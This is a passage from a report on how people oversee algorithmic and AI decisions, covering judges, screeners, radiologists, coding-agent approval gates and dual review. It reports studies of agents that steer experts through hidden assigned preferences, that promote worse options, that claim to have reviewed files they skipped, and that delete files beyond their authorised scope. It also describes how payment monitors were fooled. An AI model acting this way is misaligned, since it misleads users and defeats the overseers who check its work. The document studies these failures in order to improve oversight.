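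On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. If the economists had instead assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. The results also measure success by the legal standard, so a judge who released a single parent out of concern for the children would look unskilled if the parent missed a hearing. The study covers one city, where hearings usually lasted less than five minutes and judges generally decided beforehand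 from a written report.

### What the better judges knew

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information, such as a pretrial officer's notes on a defendant's mental health.

To test whether judges benefited from information the first algorithm lacked, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from only the facts available to the first. The better judges outperformed their predicted decisions, so the extra information was helping them. The worse judges did worse than their predicted decisions, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise.

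In a survey about money bail, the better judges put far more weight than the worse judges on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and far less on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to set a sum of money to pay. A judge who knows that a defendant has an addiction can send them to treatment, and a judge who knows that a defendant has $50 can avoid setting bail at $5,000. We can't tell from the survey whether these priorities caused the better results, but they are consistent with the court records.

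The two groups had similar experience and politics. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### Agreeing for other reasons

People sometimes follow a recommendation because disagreeing has become riskier for them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. One likely reason is that a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

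Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon after the election. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions had little visible benefit.

Reviewers can also keep agreeing with a tool after its recommendations change. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool for immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, even though those recommendations became much more common. Supervisors offset part of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

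### Child welfare screeners who resisted bad scores

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A tool uses the family's records to score each report from 1 to 20, predicting whether the county will later remove the child from home.

For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong data, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the correct scores would have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. This held even for high scores, where deciding not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it,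 so staff had not simply been ignoring it.

The call screeners had heard the caller's account, which gave them information the tool didn't have, and they could look up the family's records themselves. A low score for a family with several recent investigations was a clear sign that something was wrong. The bail judges had much less information, because they usually decided before the hearing, using the same report that contained the algorithm's score.

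But the fault was fairly easy to catch, because a score calculated without some records will often look odd to someone who can see those records. Staff might do much worse at catching a subtly wrong score calculated from the right data. The study also measured decisions against corrected scores, so it doesn't show whether the children were safer.

Overrides in the same county also reduced the racial gap in decisions. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions. The smaller gap is good evidence that staff changed the pattern of decisions, but it doesn't show how many of the individual changes were right.

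### Radiologists with good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can combine a machine's information with their own. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray plus an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the X-ray plus the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The AI's estimates did not use the clinical history.

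The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The advice made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing patients' clinical histories did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

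Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that could together explain the results. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both estimates were based on the same X-ray.

The second mistake amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow is three times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the probability from 20% to about 43%. If the AI's report is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will multiply the odds by three again and reach 69%.

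Radiologists who give the AI too little weight only lose some of its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make them less accurate than they were without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its answer. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's answer with their own judgment correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees both the case and the AI's answer.

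Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test. The AI was an image classifier from 2019. A newer system that reads clinical histories might take away much of the radiologists' advantage, and one that explains its estimates might make double counting easier to avoid.

### Reviewers who missed the largest errors

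Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a 2021 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two estimates were almost identical for each profile, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

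When the students had to accept the model's estimates unchanged, 66% chose to use the model. Letting them adjust the estimates raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments lowered accuracy. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with small errors.

An override that works like this is a worse safeguard than none, because it makes people more willing to use the system without stopping its worst mistakes. However, the students had no special expertise, and a short profile gave them little chance of spotting a large error. A teacher who knew the person might have spotted and corrected it.

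In the European Commission's study, hiring and lending professionals followed a discriminatory AI about as often as one designed to be fair. Despite their relevant experience, they did not filter out the discrimination.

Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they wanted guidance on when to override the system. Because this was an experiment, nobody had to explain a rejection to a real applicant. Reviewers would also need to see many decisions together to notice discrimination, since rejecting one qualified woman may look like a close call.

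### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

In the studies so far, researchers had some standard for deciding who was right, but much professional work involves choices where experts could reasonably disagree. In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a randomised trial of how an AI agent affects such choices. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, and the company described the work in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

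Fifty professional analysts estimated the effect of an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. They all had experience of causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. Each analyst had to make five choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with both options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
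|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per dollar of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how each group changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

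For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to make the best honest case for that option, but to switch if the data clearly supported the other one. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions.

Choices like these can decide the result. If the programme greatly helps a few large farms but does nothing for many small ones, a correct calculation will make it look successful when farms are weighted by production and disappointing when every farm counts equally.

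In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time on the first four choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it. If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), which is above the usual 5% threshold. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The agent's preferences also had no statistically significant effect on how often people recommended a policy at odds with their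 own estimate.

But the agent may have shaped the recommendation earlier, through the choices that produced the estimate. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the agent's assigned sides on the first four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who reserved only the final decision for a person could therefore leave much of the outcome to the agent.

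### Why the analysts didn't notice

When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None guessed that the agent had an assigned position. They remembered most of their choices correctly, so forgetting what they did wasn't the problem.

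KIberblick reports that on 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. On 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option.

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to take a side, so 86% is not an estimate of how often people follow agents in normal work. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task falls slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer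 uses an unfamiliar language.

Ordinary agents also favor certain options. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If ten teams use that agent and reach the same conclusion, a reader may mistake their results for ten independent confirmations, even though they all rest on the same assumptions.

### Deference and error

None of this shows that the analysts made mistakes. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent every time could still have produced a sound report. Following it may have been sensible for someone with no strong view and an hour to finish.

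The agent also seems to have prevented many errors. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is less secure than the main result because the agent's preferences were assigned at random but access to the agent was not, though the gap is very large.

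The same people may therefore have produced better analyses that reflected less of their own judgment. Whether that is a problem depends on the reviewer's purpose. If a company wants correct code, the agent looks like a clear improvement. If it wants a second opinion, or someone to take responsibility for how it weighs small farms against large ones, the analyst's signature is misleading. Checking the report for errors wouldn't reveal this, because the report may not contain any.

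Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which following the AI's advice could be a mistake. In it, 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had one option that the researchers had designed to be best and three worse ones. Some people consulted an AI with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option.

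That AI raised people's odds of preferring the worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Yet in the financial scenarios, 87% of people called the simpler of the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral one. These were members of the public rating imaginary choices, so they may have had less reason to check the advice than someone spending their own money. Still, if people call a misleading adviser helpful almost as often as a neutral one, asking reviewers whether they trust a system is a poor test of whether it is trustworthy.

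### When review adds something

Whether a person and a machine work well together depends on what they are compared with. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security staff sort through e-mails reported as possible scams. Staff with the agent were 77% more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. This is strong evidence that the agent helped the staff, but the trial didn't test whether the staff improved on the agent's decisions, because it had no group in which the agent worked alone. Laws that require human review usually depend on the claim that people improve on the machine's decisions.

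In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that people with AI did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

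These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they tested systems far weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI makes it harder for reviewers to improve decisions, because people outperform it on fewer tasks. Berger and colleagues' finding that tie-breakers often sided with the AI when it was wrong is consistent with this.

A reviewer can improve a machine's decisions without being better than it at everything. The child welfare staff probably couldn't have predicted outcomes from thousands of records better than a working tool, but they had information from talking to the caller. The successful bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and knew which of it mattered. An organisation that wants useful overrides should check what information its reviewers can get that is unavailable to the machine. If there is none, the reviewers would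 need to be better than the machine at interpreting the same evidence.

Reviewers also need to learn how their overrides turned out, but bail judges get poor feedback. They may hear about it when someone they released is arrested, but they never find out whether someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that less skilled judges overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These judges then detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. A reviewer would learn more from the results of all their overrides over a year than from one shocking case.

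Even those results might not be enough to identify the best reviewers. The bail data covered more than three years and averaged about 610 cases per judge, including roughly 110 overrides. The economists could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they generally could not reliably identify those judges. A court that wanted to let only the top 10% overrule the algorithm would probably choose some of the wrong judges.

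Finally, the reviewer has to be able to recognise the error. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. People with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work, and so finished less of the test. A company that judges its staff by how much they finish would therefore reward the people who checked the least, although 20 people are too few for precise estimates.

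## Designing approval before an action

An approval gate helps only if the person examines the request. AI coding agents are a useful example because they ask for approval so often. They write software by editing files and running commands, which are typed instructions to do things like install a program or delete a folder. Under manual approval, the agent shows the user each command and waits for a click before running it.

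A long job can produce hundreds of approval requests. Reviewing 400 of them at 30 seconds each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which may be longer than the user hoped to spend on the whole job. Spending three seconds on each reduces the total to 20 minutes, but three seconds is only enough to see that a command looks familiar. People tend to check less carefully as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a safeguard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. A malicious action is much more likely to get through the second safeguard, even though it seems stricter.

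Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests, and giving up on reviewing when they were tired, rushed or overloaded with information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that the user's review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking.

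### The 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users of Claude Code to approve each command and made an automated check the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the request did not run the dangerous command, since only the displayed text had changed.

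The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught commands the other missed, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
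| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation and fits the vigilance research, but some of the decline may reflect which testers were still being tested, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

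The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real project. Knowing they were being evaluated may also have made them more careful. But only a very large difference in care would close a gap of 75 points. A more serious limitation is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and an automated check should find those easiest to catch. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

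An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's staff. The figure is for a different version of the check, used on different work, but it suggests that the check wasn't getting its results by blocking nearly everything.

### What happened in real sessions

Outside the study, users approved 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. But the same population of users rejected 39% of the work plans that Claude Code showed them, so they were evidently willing to refuse some kinds of request.

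Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check.

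This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was. Still, the result is in the same direction as the experiment's and comes from real projects.

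### Should automated checks replace routine requests?

The case for replacing permission requests is strong if people barely read them, and stronger if the alternative is no check at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission requests turned off. Removing a request that stops few dangerous commands and leads people to disable the whole system may well make them safer.

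An automated check can be better at detecting danger than at judging what the user wanted. Anthropic tested an earlier version of one such check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes may not be giving it permission to overwrite the project's history.

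Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this weakness directly. They gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files from a range of experiments, without always saying whose files the agent could delete. The products' automated checks then approved most of the actions that went too far:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
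|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help either. In nearly all these cases, the rule the agent broke wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read, so it would have had to guess the rule however carefully it read.

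The best argument for asking the user to approve an action is that they have private information, such as whose files they meant. This sort of information made some human overrides useful in child welfare and bail. But the user has to consider it when deciding whether to approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to approve every action of a simulated assistant allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages.

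Automated checks should probably replace routine approval requests, but these results don't justify removing people from important decisions. No group in the 1,053-tester study received only a few serious requests, with enough time and evidence to consider them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The earlier article calls the automated check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

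Even so, the change has spread quickly. In late October Anthropic was extending the automated check to new sessions in most of its other Claude apps, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. Most users now only have to decide which few actions should still need their approval.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

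*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of a system they oversee. The right-hand column applies them to a coding agent.

| Condition | Meaning | How approval can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does or what follows from it | The "deny" button works, but the agent reaches the same result another way |
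| Epistemic access | They know enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | The request shows a command but not which files it will delete |
| Self-control | They can choose an action and carry it through | After 200 requests, they can no longer keep their attention on them |
| Fitting intentions | They want to reduce the risk, giving other interests suitable weight | They have a deadline and want the agent to finish |

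A reviewer must meet all of these conditions to be effective. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree needed depends on the job. This is a philosophical definition supported by existing research, but Sterz and colleagues did not test whether reviewers who meet it catch more errors. The definition is mainly useful for keeping an organisation from treating a "deny" button as sufficient.

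### Sending people fewer, more important decisions

The most obvious way to use limited attention is to choose which actions need a person's review. Suppose a job produces 400 requests, four of them dangerous. A reviewer who examines them all and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop about one every two jobs. If a filter instead passes on only 20 requests, including three of the dangerous ones, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each in the same total time. If that raises the catch rate to 60%, the reviewer will stop almost two per job. The fourth dangerous request goes through unreviewed, so the filter's misses limit how many any reviewer can stop.

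Anthropic describes a filter of this kind in Claude Code. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Other actions, including most commands, go to an automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. This rule detects an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but it doesn't alert the user when the check wrongly allows a single very serious action.

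*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes deciding whether to require approval before an action mainly by how much harm the action could do and whether someone can reverse it. The other criteria are how soon the action must happen, whether a reliable independent check exists, and whether an attacker could have shaped the information behind it. Severe or irreversible actions would need a person's approval if there is time for a proper review. For reversible actions at high volume, the paper predicts that auditing a sample afterwards will catch more errors than requiring approval for each one, but nobody has tested this yet.

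*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About two-thirds wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

There is less evidence that people refuse more often when they get fewer requests. In Yan's experiment, each participant supervised 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the task. One group decided on all 18, while another decided on only the ten that a model had flagged, including all seven excessive ones. The second group approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first. Eighteen requests are too few to exhaust anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of cutting 500 requests to five. It suggests that fewer requests are not enough if people don't recognise what is wrong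 with those that remain. Some participants may also have been happy to let the assistant exceed its task, for example by calling the airport to confirm a flight.

### Asking about the plan before the steps

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it shows what the agent is trying to do. The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the share of bad plans that users caught. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody knows how many of the 61% they accepted were bad.

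Some evidence suggests that failures often begin with the plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so returning the agent to an earlier point would only have repeated the mistake. Humans have not fully checked the AI's judgments. It estimated that human review could have reached the problem in only about a third of the runs, which is a reason not to expect too much of plan approval.

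An agent can also depart from an approved plan or carry it out in a way the user did not expect. Approving a plan therefore works best if the approval also sets limits that software can enforce afterwards.

Yang and colleagues set clear limits by adding a sentence to each request specifying which files, environment and owner the task covered. When the automated checks judged the same recorded actions again, they approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the new sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

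The researchers wrote those sentences from the answer key, so they always stated the right limits. Real users will forget some limits or won't want to commit to them. In Yan's experiment, a third group could set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask me", which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, the highest rate of any group. It may be more practical for the agent to propose the limits in its plan ("I will delete only your files, and only in the test environment") and let the user correct them.

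### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees a recommendation first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then notices the facts that fit it. The remedy is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the recommendation.

In the best-known experiment on this, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI recommendations and explanations with designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction would therefore probably reject the more effective design. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more from these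 designs than others did.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts more specifically that reviewers who see the machine's verdict before the case will miss more of the errors the machine missed than reviewers who see the case first. It notes that the existing evidence for this is indirect. An organisation could test the prediction cheaply by randomly varying the order in which its reviewers see the case and the verdict.

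Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer suits some decisions better than others. A caseworker can calculate a claimant's benefit before seeing the software's figure. A request to run a command already shows what the agent is trying to do, so the user would have to decide earlier what it should be allowed to access. In the analysts' trial, participants usually saw the agent's assessment before forming their own, so asking for their choice first might have made a real difference. This method duplicates some of the work, so it is only worth using on a small number of important cases.

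### Evidence that does not come from the agent

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is checking whether the agent's account makes sense, and such accounts are not always reliable. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files.

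Reviewers can't always tell from the exact command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the permission request did not make clear how the command would affect the user's files. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most commercial approval requests show a raw command on a single line, while more informative displays tend to be used for plans and file edits.

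A better approval request would list the files that the command will delete, who owns them and whether a backup exists, using information that the system gets from the computer and not from the agent. A survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that this kind of evidence may help. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. The survey can't show that inspecting the changes caused this, because more careful people may do both. Among developers who reviewed code carefully in general, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

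Anthropic applied the same principle to its automated check. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. In the company's tests, adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the check worse at detecting overreach. The drawback is that the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

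More evidence also helps only if the reviewer knows the rule. In Yang and colleagues' tests, giving the checks information about who owned each file made no overall difference when the request didn't specify whose files it covered. When it did specify this, access to the results of earlier actions cut the share of out-of-scope actions approved from 9% to 2%.

### How two approvers can share one mistake

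Requiring two people to agree seems an obvious safeguard for the most serious actions. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%. The general rule is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

The last term can be high because the commands that get past the first reviewer are usually harder to spot. Suppose half of all dangerous commands are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer then misses 50% overall. Both miss 1% of the obvious commands and 81% of the subtle ones, or 41% overall, compared with 25% if their misses were unrelated. This overlap can occur even if the reviewers work separately and never talk to each other.

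The 1,053-tester study shows this pattern between people and an automated check. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

Two reviewers can also share a mistake because they read the same misleading summary, or because each relies on the other to be thorough. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Luca Zanolini (2026) of AI monitors that approve payments. Every attack that reliably fooled the monitors came through a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes was equally safe and blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% under the best voting rule. The second approver should therefore look at different evidence. For instance, one engineer could read the command while the other checks the list of files and the backup.

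There is little evidence that a second person helps. Working in pairs did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator study. Hospital nurses often double-check one another's medicines, but Alain Koyama and colleagues' 2020 review of 13 studies found too little evidence to say that this reduces errors.

The second check also has to save more than it costs. In the repayment-letter example, a second reviewer who was as good as the first, and whose misses were unrelated to the first's, would be worth about $5 a letter after costs. The second reviewer would have to catch at least 47% of the errors the first had missed to cover the cost of the review. Two-person approval makes most sense for rare actions that could do enormous damage, and for actions where one person might act dishonestly, because that person would then have to recruit or deceive another.

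### Measuring whether the reviewer catches anything

The 1,053-tester study was possible because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. An organisation can test its own approval process the same way by occasionally replacing the text of a request with one the reviewer should refuse, and recording whether they do. Approving the fake request must have no effect, as in the study.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true catch rate from about 26% to 88% (the 95% confidence interval), while catching 60 out of 100 narrows this to about 50% to 70%. Planting 100 errors in one person's work would take months or make the errors suspiciously common. Measuring a whole team is easier and makes the results harder to misuse against individuals.

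The planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones, because reviewers who catch an absurd command may still miss a plausible one aimed at the wrong folder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often reviewers miss the machine's errors with how often they miss errors from other sources. If they miss the machine's more often, they probably share some of its blind spots. The paper also recommends changing the test cases regularly and keeping them secret.

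An easier test compares the number of overrides with the number of errors. If an audit finds that a machine gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers override ten, they catch at most 20% of the errors. This is only an upper limit, because all ten overrides might have been of correct decisions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the task rather than growing trust. A company that turns these approvals into permanent permissions may be automating choices its users never really made.

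### Time, and the freedom to say no

Requests that arrive faster than a competent person can assess them don't belong in an approval queue. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. The workshops recorded how people felt about the work but did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

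Managers can fairly easily compare how long reviewers spend on a case with how long a careful review takes. It's harder to tell whether reviewers feel free to refuse. Sterz and colleagues point out that if reviewers have to file a report after each override, they may let a bad decision through because they have no good explanation ready. An organisation that requires these reports may ask for nothing when reviewers approve, which makes agreeing with the machine less work. It could ask for a short reason on a random sample of approvals, which would even out the burden and reveal who had read the case.

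A reviewer may also have another responsibility that conflicts with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness by the software that ranks them. A developer who approves an agent's commands has a similar conflict, since they want the feature finished and each refusal delays it. This conflict is tolerable for routine work, because the developer usually also suffers if the agent breaks something. But someone who isn't responsible for the deadline should decide whether to approve an action that could delete customers' data, and their manager should not count the delay against them.

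## Designing ways to stop, undo and appeal

Even a careful approval process lets some harmful actions through, so people also need ways to stop an action that has begun and repair the damage. To stop it, someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, get the authority to intervene, reach a control that works, and leave everything in a safe state. The harm usually keeps growing during each step.

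Suppose an agency sends 4,000 repayment letters every working day, and a software update makes a quarter of them wrong.

| Step | What happens | Working days | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Enough claimants complain for staff to see a pattern | 10 | 10,000 |
| Diagnose | Staff compare letters with payslips and find the faulty rule | 5 | 5,000 |
| Get authority | A senior manager agrees to stop collecting money | 3 | 3,000 |
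| Reach the control | The contractor that runs the software schedules the change | 2 | 2,000 |
| Make safe | Staff pull printed letters and cancel planned deductions | 1 | 1,000 |

A faster stop button would prevent at most 2,000 of the 21,000 wrong letters. Checking 50 random letters a day would help much more, because about 12 of the first 50 would be wrong. If the caseworker who found them could pause all letters immediately and diagnose the fault later, the agency would send only about 1,000 wrong letters. Knight Capital instead looked for the fault while its software kept trading.

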